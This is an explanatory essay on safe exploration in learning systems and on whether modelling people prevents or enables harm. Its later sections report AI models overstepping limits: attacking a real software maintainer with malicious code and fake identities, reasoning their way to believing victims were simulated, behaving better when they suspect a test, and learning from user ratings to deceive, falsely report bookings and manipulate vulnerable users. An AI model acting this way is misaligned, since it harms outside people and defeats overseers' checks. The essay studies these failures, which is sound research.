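The first two steps limit how often the learner makes a mistake, and the third limits how bad any mistake can be.

The rate of asking can fall extremely slowly. The table treats the proven bounds as exact and ignores constants and logarithms. It gives how many times longer a run must be before the rate halves:

| Measurements describing each situation | 2024 bound | 2025 bound |
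|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 × 4 = 64 | 16 |
| 2 | 1,024 | 64 |
| 10 | 4.4 trillion | 4.2 million |

A real learner might do better than its bound, but for a controller with ten sensors, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the engineer will be spared many questions.

### Traps, and nobody to ask

In the 2024 problem, the learner only has to avoid catastrophe. The later bound comes from Plaut and colleagues' 2025 work on irreversible dynamics, which adds a reward and allows traps. They start the mentor and the learner from the same state and compare their total rewards. If the mentor reaches heaven while the learner falls into hell, the learner's regret grows with every step, so an agent stuck in hell no longer counts as optimal. They prove that any algorithm whose total regret goes to zero in the catastrophe problem can be used unchanged in this one, where its average regret goes to zero.

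The learner still never observes the reward, so it aims only to match the mentor. A fan controller whose mentor follows the old fan schedule would learn that schedule and save no electricity. Kosoy's learner can do better. It reaches the best possible reward if its mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one, but the proof of this requires a finite number of states.

Plaut and colleagues don't consider their algorithm ready for practical use. It needs a perfect measure of how similar two situations are. They compare this to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which is still a major open problem. In their example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray usually carry similar cancer risks, but if the risk jumped at 3 mm, the measure would have to treat the two as very different. The learner must also observe everything relevant. Suppose the engineer knows that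 someone is working in the archive room and would give it more air, but none of the controller's inputs show that anyone is there. The controller can't distinguish that hour from one when the room is empty, so it may reuse an answer that was safe only for the empty room.

In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2026) drop the mentor because supervising every deployed system may be impractical. Their learner can either follow an existing policy, which earns at most 1 but could lose any amount, or abstain and earn 0. They assume that the policy works in familiar situations and that its reward changes gradually as situations become less familiar.

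They prove that a learner that always acts in the first round can have infinite expected regret. They also prove that caution can't help if every situation is far from familiar, since the learner then has no safe way to find out whether acting would be beneficial. Their algorithm draws a boundary around the familiar situations and always abstains outside it. Inside, it divides situations into small groups and keeps acting in each group until the evidence shows that acting there does harm.

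Unlike the learner with a mentor, this learner observes its reward, so it can miss harm that the reward leaves out. It also needs an option that is always safe. The old fan schedule might serve as one, much like the backup policies in work on safe exploration, but switching the fans off would not.

### Mentee

The theorem that thorough exploration ends in destruction or incapacity led Cohen and colleagues to design an agent called Mentee, which leaves all of its exploring to a mentor. Mentee assigns probabilities to many models of the world and of the mentor's policy. It hands over control with probability

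β = Σ_m Σ_k [1/(m²(m + 1))] · min(1, ηV(m, k)/m).

Here V(m, k) is the information that Mentee expected, *k* steps ago, to gain from following the mentor for *m* steps, and η sets how readily Mentee defers. The sum runs over every length *m* and every *k* below *m*. Including recent values makes Mentee more likely to follow the mentor for a whole stretch. Suppose a demonstration would show which of two models is correct. Mentee expects to gain 1 bit from it if the models are equally likely, but only 0.08 bits if one has a probability of 99%.

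Mentee starts with a finite amount to learn, so the probability that it defers to its mentor falls to zero. Cohen and colleagues also prove that, in the limit, Mentee earns at least as much reward as its mentor would from the same position. Like asymptotic optimality, this is a weak guarantee for an agent already in a trap.

The test environment for Mentee was a 10-by-10 grid. Some squares gave a reward of 1 three quarters of the time, and others were traps that gave −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward than its mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which kept exploring until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor in only 6.7% of steps. This is encouraging because the mentor contributed only knowledge of the traps, with no skill at finding rewards.

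However, every trap on that grid lowered Mentee's reward. When Mentee isn't deferring to its mentor, it takes whichever action has the highest expected reward, and Cohen and colleagues offer no guarantee that those actions are safe. Suppose Mentee controls the fans and its engineer never turns them off. If Mentee predicts that turning them off would save electricity, it may do so without asking. The mentor prevents harm from trial and error, but Mentee can still cause harm by pursuing a reward that doesn't account for people.

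*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) addresses this with an agent that plans for the worst case. The agent collects models of the world, starting with the most probable, until they cover, say, 95% of its belief. It then judges each plan by the model in which that plan does worst. If one of those models predicts no reward after the fans go off at 2 p.m., the agent avoids turning them off, no matter how much electricity the other models predict that would save.

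Under an assumption about the models it considers, a pessimistic enough agent will very probably never cause any event from a chosen class unless the mentor has already caused that event. The designers don't have to list the events. But the guarantee covers only the first occurrence of each event, so it would no longer cover "fans off on a weekday" if the engineer had once turned the fans off on a weekday for maintenance. Exact calculations for this agent are also intractable in general.

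### A person blocking moves in Atari games

In *Trial without Error*, an early practical experiment, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) put a person between the learner and its environment. They chose one kind of catastrophe in each of three Atari games: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner.

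One of the researchers watched every frame of a slowed-down game for about four and a half hours. Whenever the learner attempted a catastrophic move, the researcher replaced it with a safe one and penalized the learner. The team then trained a classifier to imitate these decisions, and the classifier took over for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training.

The learners caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game without oversight. With oversight, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, oversight reduced deaths from one in 200 frames to one in 10,000, which is still about 100 deaths per million frames.

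Road Runner was harder partly because the learner could earn points by dying and replaying an easy level. With an early version of the classifier, the learner discovered after 16 million frames that it could get killed by waiting in the top right corner, where the classifier failed to block it. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the training labels, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

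Penalizing a Pong learner for catastrophic actions without blocking them did not stop the catastrophes, even after a person had overseen its early training. The learner kept causing them because it gradually forgot how bad they were and had to repeat them to relearn this.

The researchers calculated the labor for Pong as

0.8 seconds per frame × 166 frames per attempted catastrophe × 120 attempts,

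or about 4.4 hours. A safer learner would have needed far more supervision. After some training, the Pong learner attempted a catastrophe only once in about 100,000 frames. At that rate, collecting 120 examples would take 110 days of continuous watching. For Montezuma's Revenge, where a learner might need 100 million frames to find all the dangerous ledges, Saunders and colleagues estimated at least a year. These figures reflect the slow learners of 2017, but rare dangers still give a classifier few examples to learn from.

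### Noticing that something is unfamiliar

A person who doesn't watch every step depends on the learner to call for help. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested this in CoinRun, a game where an agent has to reach a coin. The coin was always at the far right during training but could be anywhere in the test, where the agent could ask for help from a second agent trained on levels with the coin in varying places.

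Asking improved the results. But when the agent asked because it was uncertain what to do, it usually asked at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely when it reached a coin in the middle of a level. Asking at random times worked better than asking when uncertain. The best of the methods that asked in response to unusual observations only matched random asking.

To find out why, the researchers trained two programs directly on the test levels to decide when to ask. One received the game's image and asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The other received the agent's internal state and asked more often when the coin was absent, mainly near ledges. The agent's internal state apparently didn't represent the coin, since running to the right had been enough to earn the reward.

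People on an office floor could be like that coin. If a controller's reward never depends on them, it may learn an internal description that leaves them out, and then it can't detect when somebody is in an unusual place. A learner that asks for help doesn't have to predict what people want or suffer, but it still needs some sign that they are there. Researchers are still studying this problem. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) provides a set of test environments where a learner has to decide when to hand over control without having practiced with an expert.

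### A mentor who doesn't recognize the danger

A mentor can avoid a danger without knowing about it. Suppose the old fan schedule happens to give the archive room enough air, and the engineer doesn't know that anyone works there. If she demonstrates the old schedule, the employee with asthma is safe. But if the controller asks for permission to lower the fan speed, she may look at the CO2 reading in the main office and approve the change.

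Cohen and Hutter also distinguish between asking a mentor for a demonstration and asking for permission. A mentor might never happen to take a complicated sequence of actions that ends in disaster, yet fail to recognize it when someone else begins it. Demonstrations are therefore safer than permission when the danger is hard to recognize. Cohen and colleagues prefer letting the mentor block actions when the mentor can reliably recognize risky ones, because blocking interferes less with a learner that is otherwise doing well.

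Neither arrangement helps if the mentor's habits are dangerous. An engineer who has always given the archive room too little air will teach the controller to do the same, and the controller will incur no regret in the mathematical sense. Plaut and colleagues argue that high-stakes systems should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if none exists, it may be better not to build the system.

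### Harm that appears months later

Saunders and colleagues tested only catastrophes that a person could prevent at the last moment. They point out that losing a point in Pong is different, because the decisive mistake may come hundreds of frames before the point is lost. Lung damage from years of stale air is a more extreme case, because no action in any single hour looks like the one to block.

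Mentee's experiment used a discount factor of 0.99 per step. If each step were an hour, an injury six months away would count for less than a billionth of a billionth of its full weight, even if the reward included it.

The 2025 theorem handles delay better because it compares the learner's whole run with the mentor's and doesn't discount later rewards. If the mentor's habits prevent slow harm, a learner that follows them closely should too. But the proof assumes that the mentor's policy never changes. Suppose an engineer approves a low fan speed all winter and discovers in June that it made people ill. She would change her answer, but the controller would still have all her answers from the winter, and the theory includes no way to retract them.

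### No time to ask

A person can easily keep up with a fan controller that acts every few minutes. The model race cars used to test safe exploration choose an action 60 times a second, so a car would take 48 actions in the 0.8 seconds a person needed to judge one frame of Pong. Saunders and colleagues rule out their method for tasks that are inherently this fast.

Software agents can usually wait for an answer, but answering their questions can take people a lot of time. If 1,000 agents each issue 1,000 commands a day and ask about 1% of them, people have to answer 10,000 questions a day. At 30 seconds each, that is about 83 hours of work, or full shifts for about ten people. Thirty seconds may also be too short to judge an unfamiliar command.

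A classifier can answer immediately, but the Road Runner learner found a case that one missed. Abstaining is also quick, and it suits an agent that can leave a file alone until someone has looked at it. A car at full speed can't wait for a person, so its engineers have to decide how it will handle dangerous cases before it starts moving.

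## The argument that modelling people prevents harm

Most methods for making trial and error safe borrow someone else's knowledge of people. An engineer who sets a minimum airflow knows that somebody might be in the room, and so does a mentor who never turns the fans off. It seems simpler to give the optimizer this knowledge directly. The argument for doing so has three premises:

1. The first time a system could cause a particular harm, it avoids it only by luck, because of outside limits, or because it foresees the harm.
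2. To foresee harm to people, a system has to predict how its actions will affect them.
3. A system that foresees a harm will avoid it.

If the first two premises are true, a system without a human model can avoid a new kind of harm only by luck or because somebody else has ruled it out. The third premise adds that a sufficiently good human model would be enough to avoid such harm.

### Avoiding a harm the first time

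The first premise covers only the first opportunity, because a learner can use experience after that. It matters most when the harm is permanent, because then even one trial is too many.

A learner can also avoid harm by being cautious, without predicting that anyone will get hurt, so the list of three ways is not quite complete. In the earlier example, SafeOpt wouldn't open the damper to 80% because its estimate of the air there, although good, was too uncertain. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent avoids events that its mentor has never caused.

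A cautious learner also refuses harmless actions, however. One overcautious learner in the simulations by Yang and colleagues explored only about 1% of what it could have explored safely. A learner that could predict which unfamiliar actions hurt people could try the rest. So a weaker version of the premise still holds, which is that a learner without foresight, limits or luck must either refuse most new actions or sometimes hurt people.

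A model that predicts an asthma attack in stale air probably learned to do so from records of attacks that people have already had. It saves the learner from repeating those trials, but it offers much less protection against harms that nobody has recorded or understood. Builders used asbestos for decades before doctors established that it causes cancer, and a model of people based on the medical knowledge of the time would not have predicted the harm.

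### What a learner has to predict

If harm means leaving someone worse off than they would otherwise have been, predicting what will happen to a person isn't enough to detect it. The learner also has to estimate what would have happened to the same person under a different action. *Counterfactual harm*, by Richens, Beard and Thompson, turns this idea into a formula. The harm done by action *a* in situation *x*, when the outcome was *y*, is

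h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) · max(0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)).

Here *ā* is the default action, such as the old fan schedule, and *U* measures how good an outcome is for the person. The sum runs over every outcome *y*\* that the default action might have produced. P is the probability of that outcome for this person, given what actually happened to them. The maximum with 0 means that people who did better than they would have under the default don't cancel out people who did worse.

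The paper's medical example compares two treatments for a disease that half of all patients survive without treatment. Treatment A cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment B cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction that nobody can predict. Both treatments have a survival rate of 80%.

Let survival be worth 1 and death 0, and let no treatment be the default. Patients who die after treatment A would have died without it, so it does no harm. A patient who dies after treatment B had a 50% chance of surviving untreated, so the average harm is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. In other words, treatment B kills one patient in ten who would otherwise have lived. It makes up for this by saving more of the patients who would have died:

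| Treatment | Survival | Gain over no treatment | Average benefit | Average harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| B | 80% | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

A learner rewarded for survival has no reason to prefer either treatment. Richens and colleagues propose subtracting λ times the harm from its reward, so that any positive λ makes it choose treatment A. They also used the method to choose drug doses, with a model of patients' responses learned from randomized trials. The doses it chose were significantly less harmful than the usual method's and about as effective.

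However, aversion to harm can lead to more deaths. Suppose treatment B cured 82% of patients and killed 18%. Its average harm would be 0.09, and a learner with λ above about 0.22 would still choose treatment A, even though two more patients in every hundred would die. Many doctors would agree with that choice, though the patients who would die because of it might object.

### Why survival rates are not enough

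Richens and colleagues also prove that learners unable to reason about what would otherwise have happened will pursue harmful policies after some changes in their environment. The treatments can be used to show why. Imagine a second hospital where the two drugs work the other way around, perhaps because its patients have different allergies:

| | Survival at both hospitals | Harm at hospital 1 | Harm at hospital 2 |
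|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 80% | 0 | 0.1 |
| Treatment B | 80% | 0.1 | 0 |

Suppose a learner's score for each patient depends only on the patient's situation, the treatment and whether the patient survived. All of these have the same statistics at both hospitals, so each treatment's average score is the same at both. If treatment A scores higher, the learner will choose it at both hospitals, including hospital 2, where A needlessly kills people. If treatment B scores higher, the learner will cause the same harm at hospital 1. If the scores are equal, the learner may pick the harmful treatment at either hospital.

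The designer could record causes of death and penalize deaths from allergic reactions. That would solve this problem, but only because the designer already knew to look for allergies. At a third hospital, the treatment might cause fatal heart failure instead.

This is a strong reason to think the second premise is true and that it requires more than good predictions. A learner could predict every survival rate perfectly and still choose the harmful treatment. But the proof shows only that some change in conditions will make such a learner harmful, not that every change will. It also gives no way to get the missing information. A randomized trial with 80% survival among treated patients and 50% among untreated ones is consistent with a harm of anywhere from 0 to 0.2, depending on how many of the treated patients who died would have died anyway. To narrow that range, researchers need to know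 something about how the drug works.

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* offers another definition, which differs from the counterfactual formula when an action causes one bad outcome and the alternative would have caused another that was equally bad. Suppose a press crushes a worker's left hand, and any other setting would have crushed the right one. If the default was one of those other settings, the counterfactual formula gives no harm. The other definition can still count the injury as harm, which seems better. Both definitions require a prediction about the worker, though, so the disagreement doesn't affect the premise.

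A system can often protect people by predicting something that stands in for them. A fan controller that keeps CO2 below a limit in every room protects the occupants' lungs without modelling them, because someone else has already worked out how CO2 affects people and set the limit accordingly. So the second premise is true of the engineer and the controller together, but not always of the controller alone.

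### Foresight in place of trials

A system that can predict harm can reject an action without trying it. In the simulated house in Brussels, the model-free learners practiced for the equivalent of 34 years. A planner with equations for the house can predict that turning off the heat in January will leave the family cold.

A learned world model is less reliable, because it makes mistakes where it has little data. In the model race car study by Vignola and colleagues, foresight kept penalties during training lower when the learner allowed for errors in its own predictions. But this is evidence about physical hazards, since the car's model predicted only the car's movements and the obstacles were tires, which don't step into or out of the way as a person might.

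Optimization makes errors in a model of people more harmful. Suppose a controller can choose among 1,000 combinations of fan and damper settings, and 50 of them would make someone ill. Its model rejects 45 of the harmful combinations and none of the safe ones, which leaves 5 harmful combinations among 955. If the controller picked one at random, the risk would fall from 5% to about 0.5%. But the controller picks the combination that is cheapest to run, and the harmful ones may well be cheap because they move so little air. It could pick one of the five every time. A model that is wrong about only a few actions can therefore fail to prevent any harm if those actions score well.

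### Rewarding a learner for other people's prospects

The argument works best when a learner both predicts what will happen to people and counts it in its reward. *Be Considerate* (2021), by Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues, describes a learner of this kind. Besides its own task, it receives a reward for how well others can be expected to do in the environment it leaves behind. In the basic version, its reward at the end of the task is

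α₁·r + γ·α₂·Σ P(V)·V(s′).

Here *r* is the learner's own reward, *s′* is the state it leaves behind, and V(s′) is the total reward that someone else could expect from that state on. What others want may be uncertain, so the learner uses a probability P(V) for each possible V. The weights α₁ and α₂ set how much its own task and other people's prospects count.

Suppose a robot has borrowed a ladder. Returning it takes two extra steps, and the robot loses 1 point for each. Someone who needs the ladder and can't find it will lose 10 points looking for it. If α₁ is 1 and someone is certain to need the ladder, the robot returns it as long as α₂ is above about 0.2. If there is only a 1 in 20 chance that anyone will need it, the expected loss is 0.5 points, and α₂ has to be above about 4.

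In grid-world experiments, changing the weights produced behavior that ranged from self-centered to selfless. The kitchen robot in *Epistemic Side Effects* used the same approach and avoided hiding the dishes and knocking over the wet-floor sign. These results clearly show that a learner can protect people by predicting and counting what happens to them. But the worlds were very small, and the designers supplied the information about what people want. A person whom the designers left out, such as the employee in the archive room, would have a probability of zero, so the learner would not consider them at all. And if the reward depends only on what people can do afterward, it does not count a headache that clears up before the task ends.

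*Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019) describes a method that doesn't need a separate account of what people want. The learner simulates swapping places with another agent and uses its own experience to estimate how good the other's situation is. In two grid worlds, this showed some potential to reduce harm to others. The researchers expect it to complement general penalties for side effects. The method works only for harms that both the learner and the other agent can suffer, such as being hit. A fan controller that simulated being at a desk in stale air would detect no harm, because it doesn't breathe.

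### An attack that the model itself called harmful

The third premise is the weakest. In the grid worlds, foreseeing harm changed what the learner did because its designers had included the harm in its reward. Without that step, a system could predict a harm and still be no less likely to cause it. The premise would need to be that a system avoids a harm it foresees if it gives that harm enough weight.

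Even that version depends on the system using its knowledge when it acts. The best evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes how its security team noticed unusual data transfers on July 28, 2026, during a hacking test in which models were supposed to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026), AISI reviewed 122 runs and found that models had taken 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations in 10 of those runs. Mythos 5, a model made by Anthropic, took 17 of those actions.

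In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project that had no connection with the test. It then invented several people to pressure the maintainer, the person who decides which changes the project accepts. The maintainer acted as an outside limit and stopped the attack by not accepting the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

During the incident, Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better information would have stopped the attack. Long tasks produce more text than a model can process at once, so software periodically replaces the record with a summary. The researchers took a summary from just before the model submitted the code and made versions with up to 16 added statements indicating that the maintainer was a real,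 unrelated person and that the internet was real. With each version, they let the model continue the task, using simulated replies so that nobody was at risk, and separately asked it whether an attack would be harmful and out of bounds.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was not allowed. But its attack rate didn't change. With all 16 additions, it continued in every one of 25 runs. (The researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing.)

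They then added a section to the summary explicitly forbidding the attack. Mythos 5 still continued in 3 of 25 runs (12%), which is alarming but far below 100%. The prohibition reduced attacks when information about the victim had not, and in terms of the first premise it acted as a limit rather than as foresight.

Other models behaved similarly. Of the seven models in the main comparison, all except Anthropic's Opus 5.5 often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person. The result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and behavior was clear in just three models.

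### Could the models have failed to foresee the harm?

A defender of the third premise could reply that the models had the knowledge but didn't use it. Depending on the model, 11% to 57% of the runs that ended in an attack contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. The other runs contain no written sign that the model considered the harm before acting, so perhaps it never foresaw the harm in the relevant sense.

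This reply might save the premise, but it makes the argument less useful. A designer can give a system a model of people, or train it on text that contains one, but can't assume that the system will use that model during a difficult task. A system that correctly answers a direct question about harm may still ignore harm while looking for a way past an obstacle.

A second reply is that Mythos 5 expected no harm because it had wrongly concluded that the maintainer was simulated. This is probably true of some runs, but how it reached this conclusion is a problem for the reply. Järviniemi and colleagues collected 15 kinds of invalid argument from models' answers about whether the maintainer was real, all of them for the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. The most common relied on a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human developers keep such a file. Another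 was that the exercise had to have a solution, which assumes that attacking the maintainer was the intended solution. In some answers, the model took dates in 2026 as evidence that its surroundings were artificial, although the year was 2026.

Random mistakes would have pointed in both directions. The researchers call this pattern "motivated reasoning" and suggest that training may have favored models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish the task. They say their evidence for this cause is indirect because they lack details of how companies trained the models. Mythos 5 also made these mistakes more often than less capable Anthropic models, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them.

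If this is right, it is a problem for both the second and third premises. The argument treats a model of people as a source of information that stays the same whatever the system is trying to do. But if the same training shapes both a system's predictions and its actions, its predictions may become least accurate where the truth would stop it from earning a reward. The system could then have an excellent model of people in general and still be wrong about a person who is an obstacle to its reward.

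Anthropic's own account is fairly similar. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions in 9 of AISI's 43 runs with that model. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and the safeguards that normally restrict hacking were off. Bot Mutiny quotes the company as calling the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty". Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this incident and three similar ones to poor operational security, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. The last of these directly contradicts the third premise for Anthropic's own models.

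These results call for some caution because the replays started with a model that had already spent a long time on one plan and was about to carry it out, when changing course is hard. All the experiments also involved hacking challenges, where the task is to attack systems, and the researchers don't claim that the results apply elsewhere. A model might use its knowledge of people more readily in other tasks, such as booking a flight.

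### Why newer models attack less

AISI also wrote 100 new scenarios to find out whether the July incident was a fluke. Each gave a model a hacking challenge with a permitted target, and simulated the rest of the internet. The table gives the share of runs in which the model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the challenge:

| Anthropic model | Share of runs | OpenAI model | Share of runs |
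|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | 60% | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | | |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | | |

(The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because it ran out of room for text in 153 of its 200 runs.)

Anthropic's later models did much better than Mythos 5. When they held back, the reasons they gave in their written reasoning were mostly that the attack would be harmful or outside the task. This is the best evidence in the study for the third premise, because these models apparently foresaw the harm and avoided it. GPT-5.5 never delivered malicious code either, but the main reasons it gave were practical obstacles. A model that holds back because an attack looks too difficult may stop holding back when it gets more capable, which may partly explain the rising figures in OpenAI's column. GPT-6 Astra is harder to interpret.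 In 89% of runs it stated in its reasoning that the results it was getting were fabricated, so it may have thought there was nobody to hurt.

Anthropic's later models may also have improved because they more often suspected they were being tested. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as intended, in only 2% of runs. The later models suspected this much more often, and in the replays of the July incident such suspicions generally led models not to attack. A model that refrains because someone may be grading it might treat the maintainer differently if it thought nobody was watching.

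XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the change. AISI says its data can't separate the two, which seems right for now. The problem is also growing, according to audits of Mythos 5.2, a still later model. In 43% of the transcripts, up from 32% for Opus 5, an AI judge scoring evidence from the model's internal activity concluded that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a significant choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses these audits and complains that Anthropic says little or nothing about which way those choices changed, or by how much.

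## The argument that modelling people enables worse harm

The knowledge of people that helps a system foresee harm can also help it avoid getting caught. For example, a system that behaves better because it suspects a test has to know something about the people who run tests. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made a general case for caution. They argued that if an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people can, models people, then human checks on it become less informative, bugs become more dangerous, and the system comes close to being able to manipulate people. They did not consider these arguments decisive.

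### Checking a transit plan

Suppose a new city wants an AGI to design its mass transit system. Engineers first run it in isolation on data from invented cities, including some very odd ones. The plans look sensible and come with supporting figures. Kumar and Garrabrant think that whether the engineers should trust the AGI with the real city depends partly on whether it models people.

If the AGI knows only about transit, the easiest way for it to produce a plan that looks good is to produce a good plan. If it can also predict what the engineers will approve, it may instead produce a plan whose faults they will overlook.

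Suppose half of the AGI's plans are good, and the engineers approve 90% of the good plans and 10% of the bad ones. An approved plan then has a 90% chance of being good. But if the AGI tailors its bad plans to the engineers' judgment, so that they approve 90% of those too, an approved plan has only a 50% chance of being good, and their approval is no longer evidence that a plan is good.

The plans might still be better. If a model of passengers raised the share of good plans to 95%, an approved plan would be good 95% of the time, even if the engineers' check was worthless. But the engineers couldn't tell from their approvals whether the share was 95% or 50%.

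An AGI that doesn't model people may still end up with faults its engineers can't see, if they keep rejecting its bad plans and adjusting it. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this selection for hidden faults to be weaker, because it happens only when the engineers revise the system, while an AGI that models people can take their approval into account all the time.

OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes a mild real case. The company trained a language model on 60,000 comparisons of summaries by human raters, and the model learned to copy. Only 2.5% of the sentences in its news summaries were not in the original article, compared with 96.7% for summaries written by people. The raters strongly preferred the model's summaries, but the researchers thought the human ones were better and suspected that the raters were using copying as a quick sign of accuracy. The copied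 summaries were nearly always accurate, so this did little harm. But the raters' approval no longer measured what the researchers wanted, which the researchers could see because they had their own opinion of the summaries.

### A flipped sign

The argument about bugs is that they can do more damage in a system whose behavior depends on what people value. Kumar and Garrabrant give the toy example of a reward with the wrong sign. If the imaginary fan controller had this bug, it would run the fans at full speed to waste as much electricity as possible. This would be expensive but would give everyone plenty of air. A controller with a comfort penalty and the same bug would instead try to make the rooms as uncomfortable as it could.

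OpenAI made a mistake of this kind in the same 2019 project. It was training a model to continue stories in a positive tone, by raising

r − β·KL,

where *r* is the rating that a program trained on human choices predicts, KL measures how far the text has drifted from the original model's ordinary language, and β sets the strength of that penalty. A change to the code flipped the sign of the reward. This would usually have produced gibberish, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty, so the model was in effect raising −r − β·KL. It wrote fluent text that the raters would hate. They had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening of the story. The researchers were asleep and found out only after training had finished.

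This fits the argument well. The model could find the worst possible output because its training contained good information about what people disliked, whereas the same bug in a puzzle solver would have made it bad at puzzles. But the fault was obvious to anyone who read a sample, and OpenAI suggests that raters could have prevented it if they had been able to stop the training.

Kumar and Garrabrant have three further concerns. Someone could extort a system that cares about people by threatening to hurt them, although a commenter on the essay pointed out that anyone who cares about anything faces this problem. A very detailed model of a person might itself be able to suffer. And a system that predicts people who pursue goals might develop a part that pursues its own goals, though Kumar and Garrabrant think modelling people makes this only slightly more likely.

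### From predicting people to manipulating them

Kumar and Garrabrant write that "human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space". If a system can predict how an operator will respond to any message, it can also search for a message that produces a particular response.

Another commenter thought this sounded like magical thinking. Suppose a police data scientist builds a simple statistical model to predict which crimes detectives will solve. By the same reasoning, that model would be dangerously close to one that plans the perfect crime. Garrabrant explained "close" better in 2021. He meant mainly that people who inspect a system will struggle to tell whether it is modelling them honestly or manipulating them. This is easy to tell for the police model, because anyone can read its few weights, but hard for a large language model.

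The strongest experimental evidence that training can turn knowledge of people into manipulation is about language models that learn from their users' ratings. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to get a thumbs-up. Other language models played the users. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the model on the ratings, and the new version then talked to more users. The researchers used 128,000 opening situations of four kinds:

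| Situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|
| A user wants support for a harmful urge | Encourage it, even if it involves violence, theft or drugs |
| A user wants to book a trip, but the booking tool fails | Say the booking succeeded, or talk the user out of the trip |
| A user isn't sure whether to try something harmful | Leave out the bad consequences |
| A user asks a political question | Agree with the user's view, however extreme |

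The model had already had safety training and mostly behaved well at the start. The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds.

In those runs, every simulated user rewarded harmful replies, which is unrealistic for people seeking support. So the researchers made only some users "gameable", meaning that the model could get good ratings from them by harmful means. The background text suggested that gameable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that the others were independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful urges while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

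Some invented ratings show why training would lead to this:

| Policy | Thumbs-up from ordinary users | Thumbs-up from gameable users | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good advice for everyone | 80% | 40% | 79.2% |
| Harmful advice for everyone | 10% | 90% | 11.6% |
| Harmful advice for gameable users only | 80% | 90% | 80.2% |

The targeted policy scores only slightly higher than the others. If the model couldn't tell users apart, it would score higher by giving everyone good advice unless more than about 58% of them were gameable.

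The safeguards worked poorly. Adding safety examples to the training data had little effect, even when they made up 75% of it. Removing conversations that another language model judged harmful helped in some situations, but in the booking task the model stopped lying and talked users out of their trips instead. Public tests for toxic language and for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, showed no difference between the original model and the one that targeted 2% of users.

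This study's main weakness is that its users were simulated and the researchers decided what they would reward. The results therefore don't show how many real people would reward harmful advice. But the researchers found similar behavior in other models, including one with 27 billion parameters, and Cursor already trains its coding assistant on customers' reactions.

### Newer evidence about real people

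*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave an opinion on a public policy, an investment or a food supplement, then either talked with the model or read one-sided information cards. The model always had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy. In some conversations it was instructed to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, and in the others it was instructed not to deceive anyone.

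In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic when it was told to use them, compared with 8.8% when it wasn't. Both versions changed people's views more often than the cards did, but they did not differ significantly from each other. In the conversations about supplements, the version without instructions to manipulate was worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing preferences. Across the experiments, the model was not reliably more successful when it manipulated more.

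The experiment is good evidence that a current model can influence real people, but weaker evidence that manipulation caused the influence, since the conversations also contained ordinary arguments. The researchers gave the model its hidden goal, so the experiment doesn't show whether training would lead a model to manipulate people.

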